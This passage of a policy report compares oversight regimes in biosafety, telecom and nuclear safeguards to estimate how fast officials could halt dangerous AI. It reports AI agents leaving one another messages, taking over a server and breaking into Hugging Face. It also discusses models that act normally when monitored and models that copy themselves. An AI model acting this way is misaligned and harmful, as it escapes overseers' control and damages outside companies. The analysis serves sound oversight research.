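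The order's definition covered work that could cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to transmit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Unlike the 2014 pause, the definition was not limited to three kinds of virus.

Under NIH's June 2025 instructions, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, the agency would end its support for affected projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in place. NIH also required everyone with a grant to review their own research, so this pause, too, relied partly on scientists to report themselves.

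NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). NIH also halted some research on antibodies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it.

The replacement policy took more than fourteen months instead of four. When it came out, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the flagged projects would stay on hold until agencies had set up the new review body, due by 18 October, and published their guidance, due by 17 November. Another passage of the policy, however, gives agencies until January 2027 to issue guidance. In September NIH still listed the projects as paused on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, so some scientists had by then waited more than a year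 to find out whether the rules covered their work.

The new policy is much broader than its predecessors. It has no list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. It forbids funding for work that would revive an extinct pathogen or create "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. It does not forbid purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A White House group will monitor how AI is changing the field.

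### Too broad or too weak

Many microbiologists think the government has gone too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

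Other critics think officials have allowed far too much. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports their complaint that the P3CO panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead. They also object that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan during the 2014 pause. NIH replies that the Wuhan work did not meet the definition. The Inspector General did not decide who was right, but the disagreement is a good reason for someone other than the funder to apply the definition.

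The same rule can deserve both complaints, even though they seem to conflict. The 2014 pause stopped MERS research that NIH soon decided to exempt, but it did not stop the EcoHealth project, whose status NIH settled by exchanging letters with the grantee. A pause still requires someone to judge which projects it covers, often with information from the people who want to continue.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the 2026 policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Its ban depends on whether a project "could result in significant negative societal consequences", a phrase that a cautious university lawyer and an ambitious virologist will read very differently. The older rules for dual-use research covered a fixed list of agents, so scientists could easily tell whether theirs was included, but a dangerous experiment with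 an unlisted virus could fall outside the rules. Legislators face a similar choice in AI between a computing threshold, which is clear but crude, and a general description of catastrophic risk.

It is unclear which error has been worse, because nobody knows whether the pauses prevented an accident or how many discoveries the suspended scientists would have made. Even so, the breadth of the current suspension is hard to defend. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a laboratory strain would be unlikely to cause the sudden, uncontrollable pandemic that people fear from a new flu virus.

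Critics who found the old review too weak have a stronger argument about who chose the projects for review, and the 2026 policy partly addresses it. Funding agencies must now send the review body every scientist's declaration on the relevant proposals under consideration, including declarations that the work is harmless. The P3CO panel never saw the projects that others had decided not to refer. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to submit a list of the events they investigated and decided not to report.

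The policy does less for scientists whom it stops by mistake. It offers a faster review, within 30 days, but only when a senior official requests it for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. A tuberculosis researcher whose project was wrongly paused would probably not qualify and would have to wait for the ordinary review to begin.

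## Telecom: inspectors, security agreements and outage reports

Agencies that fund dual-use research mostly rely on scientists' written accounts of their own projects. British officials had much better access to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. From 2010 the company ran a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where inspectors with government security clearance read its source code and tested its products. The United States had no such laboratory. American officials accepted written promises from Chinese-owned phone companies and required all carriers to report serious outages.

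### The laboratory in Banbury

Huawei's equipment carried calls and internet traffic across Britain, so a flaw in it could have let an attacker read people's messages or shut down part of a network. The government agreed that Huawei could keep selling to network operators if it opened its products to inspection at the new Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. It could instead have told operators to stop buying from the company.

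Huawei owned the centre and employed the inspectors, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined. The inspectors needed the same clearance as intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. An oversight board began meeting in 2014, chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. METR had no such backing at Anthropic, which could drop a question METR wanted to investigate.

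Huawei still had some influence. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, although the board concluded that this had not harmed the work.

The centre did a lot of work for its size. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators that used the equipment.

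### What the inspectors found

In its 2016 report, the board was satisfied that the arrangement had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. In 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance" of this, and in 2019 it added that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had raised.

The most awkward problem was that the inspectors could not be sure they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which other software converts into a binary, the version that the equipment runs. If inspectors can convert the source code themselves and get an equivalent binary, they know they have read the code in use. Huawei's process for producing binaries was so disorderly that the centre could rarely do this. By early 2019 the company had managed a repeatable version of one product, but no British operator could install it. AI evaluators have a similar problem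 if a developer lets them test one version of a model and then runs another.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them, but any competent attacker could still exploit them. Huawei responded with a plan to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software. The board welcomed the money but described the plan as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

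The NCSC said that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working properly. That is fair as a claim about noticing danger, since few buyers of telecom equipment knew as much about its faults as the British did. The inspectors also got Huawei to fix particular faults. One was an old operating system, nearing the end of its maker's ordinary support, that ran on very many circuit boards in British networks. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and supplied eight product versions whose source code inspectors could match to the binary.

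But the board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. After a decade, the inspectors could get the company to fix the faults they found, but it was still producing new ones. The inspectors had no power to stop operators from buying the equipment in the meantime.

### Why Britain removed Huawei

By January 2020 the board had been warning about Huawei's engineering for a year and a half. The government still let the company stay in Britain's new 5G networks, but operators had to keep its equipment out of the core, the most sensitive part, and limit it to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices. On 14 July the government reversed this decision and announced that Huawei would have to leave 5G altogether.

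The United States had tightened its sanctions in between. In May 2019 it had restricted Huawei's access to American technology, but the company had stockpiled parts and could design its own replacements, and the NCSC thought the effect on Britain was manageable. On 15 May 2020 the US extended the restrictions to chips Huawei designed, if their manufacturers used American tools. The NCSC expected Huawei to have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or try to rebuild much of the chip industry without American technology. Either way, inspectors would face unfamiliar equipment produced in a hurry.

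The sanctions also stopped the inspectors from doing their job. The centre was part of Huawei's British business, which was on the US sanctions list, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected products or their designs. The NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk could not work while this continued. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November so that inspections could go on.

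The sanctions almost certainly determined the timing. The inspectors' assessment was no worse in July than in January, and the UK government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, describes the ban as a response to the sanctions. But the inspectors' findings affected how the NCSC judged the sanctions. It doubted that Huawei could safely fit new chips into old designs, citing the company's past software engineering as a reason. After ten years of good reports, Huawei might have been allowed to try.

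Politics also mattered. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had voted against their own government to try to force Huawei out. Fortune (2020) described the July decision as giving in to the United States and many in the ruling party. Ministers had reason to prefer a technical explanation, so the official account may understate this pressure. On any of these accounts, the inspectors' reports alone had not led to a ban, though they made one easier to justify once the United States had forced a decision.

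### Seven years to take it out

Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and have until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. The removal deadline is almost seven and a half years after the decision and more than nine years after the board first lowered its assurance.

Ministers also announced the ban before they had the legal powers to carry it out. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, and the government sent binding orders to 35 operators on 13 October 2022, 27 months after the announcement. According to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology rules, the orders banned the installation of new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately and set these deadlines:

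- **28 January 2023:** no Huawei equipment at sites significant to national security
- **31 October 2023:** no more than 35% Huawei equipment in full-fibre broadband access networks
- **31 December 2023:** no Huawei equipment in the core
- **31 December 2027:** no Huawei equipment in 5G networks

ISPreview (2022) reported that operators that missed a deadline risked fines of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. The government also told the telecom regulator, Ofcom, to collect information on whether operators were complying. Monitoring was easier at this stage because Ofcom only had to check whether operators had removed the equipment and no longer had to judge how dangerous it was.

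Much of the delay was deliberate. Mobile operators had three main suppliers, Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, and fixed-line broadband had only two of any size. The NCSC concluded that rushing to remove all of Huawei's equipment from British networks would be far more dangerous than leaving it in place. It was willing to let broadband operators keep buying from Huawei for a short time, because relying on a single supplier seemed worse. BT's chief executive warned that moving too fast could cause outages, and the government postponed the deadline for removing Huawei from the network core by eleven months (Fierce Network, *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*). Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, reported that the decision to remove Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years.

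A company can withdraw an AI model much faster than an operator can replace equipment on thousands of masts. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on the day the US government told it to. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A stop power is easier to use that early. If hospitals and banks had spent five years building their systems around one model, an official would have to consider, much as the NCSC did, what would fail when it was switched off.

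### Promises from China Telecom

China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, sold phone and data services in the United States for nearly two decades with authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. In 2007 the company gave the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security a letter of assurances. It promised to take all practicable measures to keep outsiders from accessing its American customers' records and communications, and to notify the agencies of certain changes to its business. If it broke these promises, the agencies could ask the FCC to revoke its authorisation.

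Team Telecom, an informal group of officials, was responsible for checking that the company kept its promises. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the group had visited China Telecom (Americas) only twice since 2007. Team Telecom had also visited ComNet, a smaller Chinese-owned carrier with a similar agreement, twice. A third carrier, China Unicom Americas, had never signed an agreement, so there were no promises to check. The group had no statutory authority or deadlines, and only a handful of staff.

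The agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom's authorisation in April 2020, during the Senate investigation and two months before its report. They argued that the Chinese government could exploit or control the company, and that the company had given them inaccurate information about where it stored American customers' records. The commissioners voted unanimously in October 2021 to revoke the authorisation and gave the company 60 days to stop providing the services it covered.

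China Telecom challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that the FCC should have held a live hearing. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the order while it considered the case, so the company had to stop long before the court decided. In December 2022 the court ruled for the FCC, holding that written arguments and evidence had been enough. Makena's manufacturer, by contrast, could keep selling its drug for the two years it waited for a hearing.

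The FCC could have revoked the authorisation at any time after 2007. It took 14 years partly because the American government's view of China changed. When the agencies asked for revocation, they cited what they had since learned about Chinese state hacking. Revoking it in 2010, without that evidence, might have been an overreaction.

That doesn't explain why officials checked so rarely. The agencies that had agreed the terms could not revoke the authorisation themselves. The FCC relied on them for national security advice, so it had little reason to look for problems they did not raise. The FRONTIER Act would also separate the official who receives reports from the one who can suspend a model.

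The authorisation also had no expiry date, so nobody had to decide whether to renew it. China Mobile, another state-owned carrier, applied to enter the American market in 2011, and the FCC took until 2019 to refuse. Officials were just as slow in that case, but China Mobile could not offer the service while it waited, whereas China Telecom could keep operating until they acted. In 2023 the FCC proposed making carriers renew their international authorisations every ten years, so officials would have to review each company again. A law on AI could similarly require officials to review each developer's most capable model on a fixed schedule and publish a decision on whether to restrict it.

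The FCC's power to revoke was also limited to regulated phone and data services, and the companies had other business in the United States. A later House committee investigation of three Chinese carriers found that the FCC's decisions had not forced them to remove their equipment or cut their ties with other telecom and technology firms, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Similarly, the US government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 did not cover internal testing.

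### What carriers report when the phones stop working

The FCC's rules on outages are a much better advertisement for monitoring. Under the rules in force in early 2024, a carrier generally had to report an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and met this condition:

users potentially affected × minutes ≥ 900,000

An outage that cut off 30,000 people for half an hour would just qualify for reporting. Separate criteria covered places such as emergency call centres, where a smaller failure could be serious. A wireless carrier had to notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, send an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. The final report had to explain the root cause, which California's AI incident reports don't have to include.

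One of the largest American outages began shortly before 3 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, when AT&T made a network change that contained a configuration error. All of its wireless customers lost voice and 5G data service. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, according to TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage*. At that scale, it passed 900,000 user-minutes in less than half a second, though it still had to last 30 minutes to be reportable.

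The outage was obvious without a report. AT&T reversed the change within about two hours, but so many phones then tried to reconnect that full service took at least 12 hours to return. The FCC did not have to order the repair, because AT&T was losing money and angering customers while its network was down. The regulator and the company both wanted service restored, whereas a company usually doesn't want to halt a profitable AI model when an official wants it to.

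The reporting system was more useful after the outage. The Congressional Research Service noted in *AT&T Network Outage* (2024) that three weeks after the outage, AT&T had not told the public exactly when it began. The FCC investigated for five months and published a detailed account of what had gone wrong. It found that AT&T restored service first to FirstNet, the network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. But AT&T did not tell those customers about the outage until three hours after it started, when their service had already been back for nearly an hour (Benton Institute, *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*).

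Later that year the FCC used recent outage data to advise all carriers on how to test and introduce changes to their networks. Nearly all of the advice restated practices that the industry had recognised for almost a decade or more, so AT&T's engineers had not lacked guidance.

Claims Journal's *AT&T February Wireless Outage Blocked More Than 92M Calls, Agency Says* (2024) reported that the FCC had referred the February outage to its Enforcement Bureau, which could have led to a fine. The FCC does not appear to have announced one since. The $950,000 settlement that AT&T agreed to that August, which people sometimes connect with the February outage, concerned a smaller failure in August 2023 that blocked emergency calls in four states. AT&T had revenue of about $122 billion in 2023, so it took in the amount of the settlement roughly every four minutes. The embarrassment of a nationwide outage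 probably worried its executives more than the settlement did.

Outages suit this kind of reporting because they happen often enough for analysts to see patterns, and carriers can measure them in the same units. Engineers can usually undo the mistake, so what officials learn from one outage can help prevent the next. But repairing the network doesn't reverse any harm to its users. The AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres, and some of those callers may have needed help that came too late.

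Many AI failures have the same features. If a chatbot goes down or a faulty update makes it give bad medical advice, its developer could count the affected users, report the cause and restore the previous version. The FCC's rules would be a good model for those cases, but much less useful for a single, irreversible event such as the theft of a model's weights.

The FCC also keeps carriers' reports confidential. Until 2004 the public could read reports on landline outages, but the commission stopped releasing them after the Department of Homeland Security warned that terrorists could use them to find weak points in the network. AI incident reports could carry a similar risk if they described a working jailbreak. But the FCC now lets state and federal agencies apply for access to outage reports, and it publishes its own findings on the largest failures, naming the company. California could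 do both with AI incidents, instead of publishing only an anonymised annual summary.

### The review board that ended with a memo

A telecom network can be in serious danger without having an outage. In 2024, American officials discovered that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecom companies. The known American victims eventually numbered at least nine. Spies who want to listen to calls need the network to keep running, so an intrusion like this would not cause the kind of failure that outage rules cover. Thieves who copied an AI model would also have no reason to disrupt the company's service.

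The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, was responsible for investigating the intrusions. President Biden had called for the board in a 2021 executive order, and it began work the following year. It examined major cyberattacks and published recommendations, but it could not demand documents or make a company change anything. Microsoft still cooperated with its investigation into a 2023 breach of government email accounts. The board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. A month after the board's report, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

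This is good evidence that an adviser without formal powers can influence a very large company. Microsoft had a lot to lose, though, because the government whose email had been exposed was also an important customer.

The board had started its Salt Typhoon inquiry only a few months before Donald Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security signed a memo that ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, and with it the inquiry. The memo did not name the board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* points out, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the official cited a commitment to ending the misuse of resources. Nothing in the memo suggests that the administration was trying to protect the telecom companies. In a letter that May, published by Senator Warner's office (2025), senators complained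 that the public was losing a fuller account of how the intrusions had happened and how serious they were.

Congress could have made the Cyber Safety Review Board harder to abolish by writing it into law. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is established by a statute that lets it demand evidence. A president can try to remove its members, but a department head can't abolish it with a memo. The Biden administration had asked Congress to put the Cyber Safety Review Board into law and give it subpoena power, but Congress had not done so.

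The voluntary agreements that give the government early access to frontier AI models are similarly fragile, because either side could abandon them without a change in the law.

Rebuilding the review board would also take time. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle on how to run its investigations (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start the Salt Typhoon review over.

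## Whether the halt can come in time

Britain gave telecom operators more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. NIH took 22 months to ask EcoHealth for a missing report, and the median drug withdrawal came six years after the first published report of harm. Whether such delays matter depends on how quickly the danger develops.

A halt comes in time only if the five steps together take less time than the response window:

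notice + report + judge + order + carry out < response window

### A slow chain and a fast one

Both chains in this table are illustrations. Some figures come from laws, bills or the events of 2026, and the rest are assumptions.

| Step | Slow chain | Fast chain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 14 days: outsiders test the model | 2 days: an embedded evaluator reads an alert |
| Report | 15 days: California's deadline | 3 days: the evaluator refers the danger within 72 hours |
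| Judge | 30 days: an agency reviews the report | 5 days: an official reaches a preliminary view |
| Order | 60 days: the company contests the order and keeps working | 1 day: a provisional order takes effect on receipt |
| Carry out | 9 days | 3 days |
| **Response time** | **128 days** | **14 days** |

The 14 days for noticing come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives one to two weeks as the minimum for a standard evaluation. The times for carrying out the halt come from OpenAI, which, after stopping its hacking test on 20 July, needed three days to shut down all work with the research model's family and nine to find the last leftover version. A company can take a public model offline much faster, as Anthropic did in June on the day the government's letter arrived.

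Judging and ordering take 90 of the slow chain's 128 days. Adopting New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would save California 12 days, less than a tenth of the total. A state that wants faster halts would gain more by deciding who can order one and whether the company may carry on during an appeal than by shortening reporting deadlines, which legislators have debated at length.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the timing of a halt depends on which warning sign starts the process. The agents broke in on 11 July, 46 days after an OpenAI team first saw agents leaving one another messages, 14 days after the first security alert, and six days after staff found that agents had taken over a server. The slow chain would have been too late from any of these starting points. The fast chain would have finished a month before the break-in if it had started with the messages in May, on the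 day of the break-in if it had started with the June alert, and eight days after the break-in if it had started with the discovery of the server takeover.

Officials could save more time by halting first and judging afterwards, as the 2026 policy on dual-use research requires of scientists. The delay would then include only noticing the problem and carrying out the halt, which take five days in the fast chain. OpenAI did roughly this on its own after the server takeover. It stopped in time but restarted two days later, before it had contained the agents. A rule requiring an outsider to approve the restart might have prevented the intrusion, even if the outsider had taken two weeks to decide.

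### How far capability grows in the meantime

While officials deliberate, the company may keep improving its models. A simple estimate of the growth is:

growth in capability = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The usual measure of capability here is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed these horizons doubling every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

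At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.2 (2^(128/110)) during the slow chain and by about 9% (2^(14/110)) during the fast chain. If the first warning concerned a model that could handle eight-hour tasks, then by the time officials in the slow chain finished judging it four months later, the company's newest model would be able to handle tasks of about 18 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula uses only the doubling time, so it avoids most of this error.

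But some doublings of the horizon require a larger gain in ability than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. Models do worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated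 horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than METR's trend.

Naam's figures give good reason to doubt that a doubled horizon means a doubled ability to do a scientist's job. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into a real company.

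The doubling time could also shrink. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Some of that acceleration may already be in the 3.6-month figure, but if the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the slow chain would allow about fivefold growth and the fast chain about 19%.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but considers runaway improvement "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress.

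Cotra's post also shows how long it could take to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. An official who had to halt the company at that threshold would have immediately faced a dispute over whether it had been crossed.

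### Faster alarms and more false ones

Officials could notice danger sooner by reacting to weaker signs, but they would also raise more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, when factories wanted to know quickly that a machine had started producing faulty goods. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the mathematics.

Suppose a company records each day how often its agents exceed their instructions. The count varies at random around a normal level until something goes wrong, and then around a higher one. Nobody knows in advance when the change will happen. The shortest average delay before a reliable alarm is roughly:

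delay ≈ ln(g) / I

Here g is the average number of days between false alarms when nothing is wrong, and I is the average information each day's count gives once something has gone wrong. If the average count rises by one standard deviation, I is 0.5.

A method called CuSum (short for cumulative sum) comes close to this limit. It keeps a running score that never drops below zero. Each day it divides how likely that day's count would be if something had gone wrong by how likely it would be if all were well, and adds the logarithm of the result to the score. The score tends to fall on ordinary days and rises by I a day on average after the change. Setting the alarm at ln(g) keeps false alarms at least g days apart on average.

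| Average time between false alarms | Delay if I = 0.5 | Delay if I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 9.2 days | 4.6 days |
| 1,000 days | 13.8 days | 6.9 days |

With I at 0.5, a more sensitive alarm saves less than five days, but false alarms across five developers would come about every 20 days instead of every 200. If each one led to a full 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, a company would spend about 31% of its time needlessly halted, compared with 4% under the less sensitive alarm.

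A government that wants to stop companies quickly without frequent false alarms needs good monitoring more than a low standard of proof. A second, independent source of evidence as good as the first would raise I from 0.5 to 1. The strict alarm would then take about seven days, which is faster than the sensitive alarm with one source, and it would produce a tenth as many false alarms. This is the best mathematical argument for embedded evaluators and detailed logs.

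The formula assumes that the company knows what misbehaviour looks like, which is sometimes true. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same limit to a language model that starts making things up, and estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) gives about 3.5 units of information. At that rate, an ideal alarm could need only two tokens, even if false alarms were 1,000 tokens apart. For misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, the value of I may be tiny. If a model behaves normally whenever it detects monitoring, I is close to zero and the alarm may never sound.

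### How much evidence a stop order should require

Suppose a mistaken halt costs C, and failing to halt when the danger is real costs H. If p is the probability that the danger is real, and a halt would prevent the harm, halting is the better choice when:

p > C / (C + H)

The company in the earlier example would lose about $1.15 billion in profit from a six-week delay. If the halt could prevent $100 billion in harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 1.1%. A three-day halt would cost about $82 million, which lowers that threshold to less than 0.1%.

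Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, and the $100 billion figure is invented. But the calculation supports letting an official order a short halt on weak evidence and requiring more evidence to extend it. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation does this by requiring the government to go to court after 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days is a long time to stop a company on weak evidence. A first order of a week or ten days would give officials time to read the logs and question the engineers. They could also start with a less drastic step, such as cutting a test off from the internet.

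The evidence required should also depend on how fast the harm grows. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by the engineer Vincent Poor for dangers in which each day of delay does more harm than the last. If the harm from a day's delay multiplies by β every day, the best alarm adds ln(β) to the daily score. For harm that doubles every 110 days, the addition is only about 0.006, which is negligible. For an agent that doubles its number of copies every two days, it is about 0.35, most of what a day of real evidence adds in the earlier example. Officials should therefore act on weaker evidence when a model is copying itself than when it is improving at the usual rate.

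### Deadlines for noticing a missing bomb's worth of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of timing decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It estimates how long a country would need to make metal weapon parts from an amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The estimates assume that the country has already built the factories, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb.

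*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the IAEA's earlier deadlines for detecting a diversion, which roughly followed these conversion times.

| Starting material | Time to make weapon parts | Earlier goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
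| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thought the estimate for metal was realistic. He calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the agency's goal for detecting such a diversion was a month, by which time the parts could be finished. A month was also too short for diplomacy to stop the country, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

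Of the five steps, the goals covered only noticing. Even a goal equal to the conversion time would have left no time to report a diversion, judge it, or order and carry out a response. The goals could still deter a country that feared getting caught, and inspectors might have discovered a diversion early. But a deadline meant to stop the bomb should equal the conversion time minus the time all the later steps take.

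An AI regulator could calculate its deadlines that way. The nearest equivalent to conversion time is the time from a given stage of development to a catastrophe. That might be hours or days for a dangerous model that thieves have copied. It might be days for dangerous agents that have reached the internet from inside a company, since OpenAI's agents needed three days to get from the public internet into Hugging Face. A developer partway through training might be weeks or months away, and one that had only the chips and the researchers would probably need longer. These are rough guesses, because nobody has made estimates for AI as careful as those for plutonium.

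In the fast chain, the steps after evaluators notice a problem take 12 days. If a training run would produce a dangerous model in 60 days, evaluators would have 48 days to notice it. If agents could cause a disaster three days after reaching the internet, the halt would come nine days too late even if evaluators noticed immediately. The company would have to isolate the agents beforehand or install a cutoff that works without an official's decision.

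Regulators would also have to revise their AI deadlines often, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The chemistry of plutonium, by contrast, has hardly changed since 1945. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium by measuring what remains, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte, which a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy in a little over two hours.

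### Steps that are hard to reverse

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. *The Closing Window* is about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. It lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

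Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling a finished model would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so officials can find a training run far more easily than a copy in use. Deleting the model after training might not solve the problem, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines, including versions saved along the way, and a developer has no reliable way to prove that it has erased them all.

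A dangerous model is harder to stop once its weights have been released. The authorities might still be able to keep the weights from spreading if the developer has shared them with only a small group, but if thousands of people have downloaded them, the authorities would have to control every machine that could run the model. An autonomous model that could copy itself to new servers might be harder still to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even those measures might fail.

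Chips spread more slowly, and large data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Whether a training ban works depends on the absolute number of chips governments can't find, because even a small share of a very large stock could be enough for a secret training run. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, but adds that widespread dispersal could be effectively permanent.

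OpenAI's clean-up in July was slow even though the company wanted to shut down its own model and knew where its computers were, which supports the point about deletion. An outside inspector dealing with an uncooperative company would have a much harder job.

Once a model has been trained, nobody can be completely certain that every copy has been deleted. Proof of deletion matters most when governments that distrust each other have to verify each other's promises. If an American regulator orders a cooperative company to delete a dangerous model, the company can remove most of the danger even without such proof.

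Whether a halt can come in time also depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so, but treats existing systems as safe enough to keep running. That line is hard to draw if AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. A government might conclude that it was already too late if it applied the definition broadly, or miss a dangerous model if it applied the definition narrowly.

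Barnett accepts that the points of no return are unclear and recommends acting early for that reason. Barnett's proposals for now are modest: tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and making developers report capabilities and incidents. They also include audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Much of this is monitoring, which Barnett values because it would help governments decide when to impose restraints and make those restraints enforceable.

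### Harms that leave time for correction

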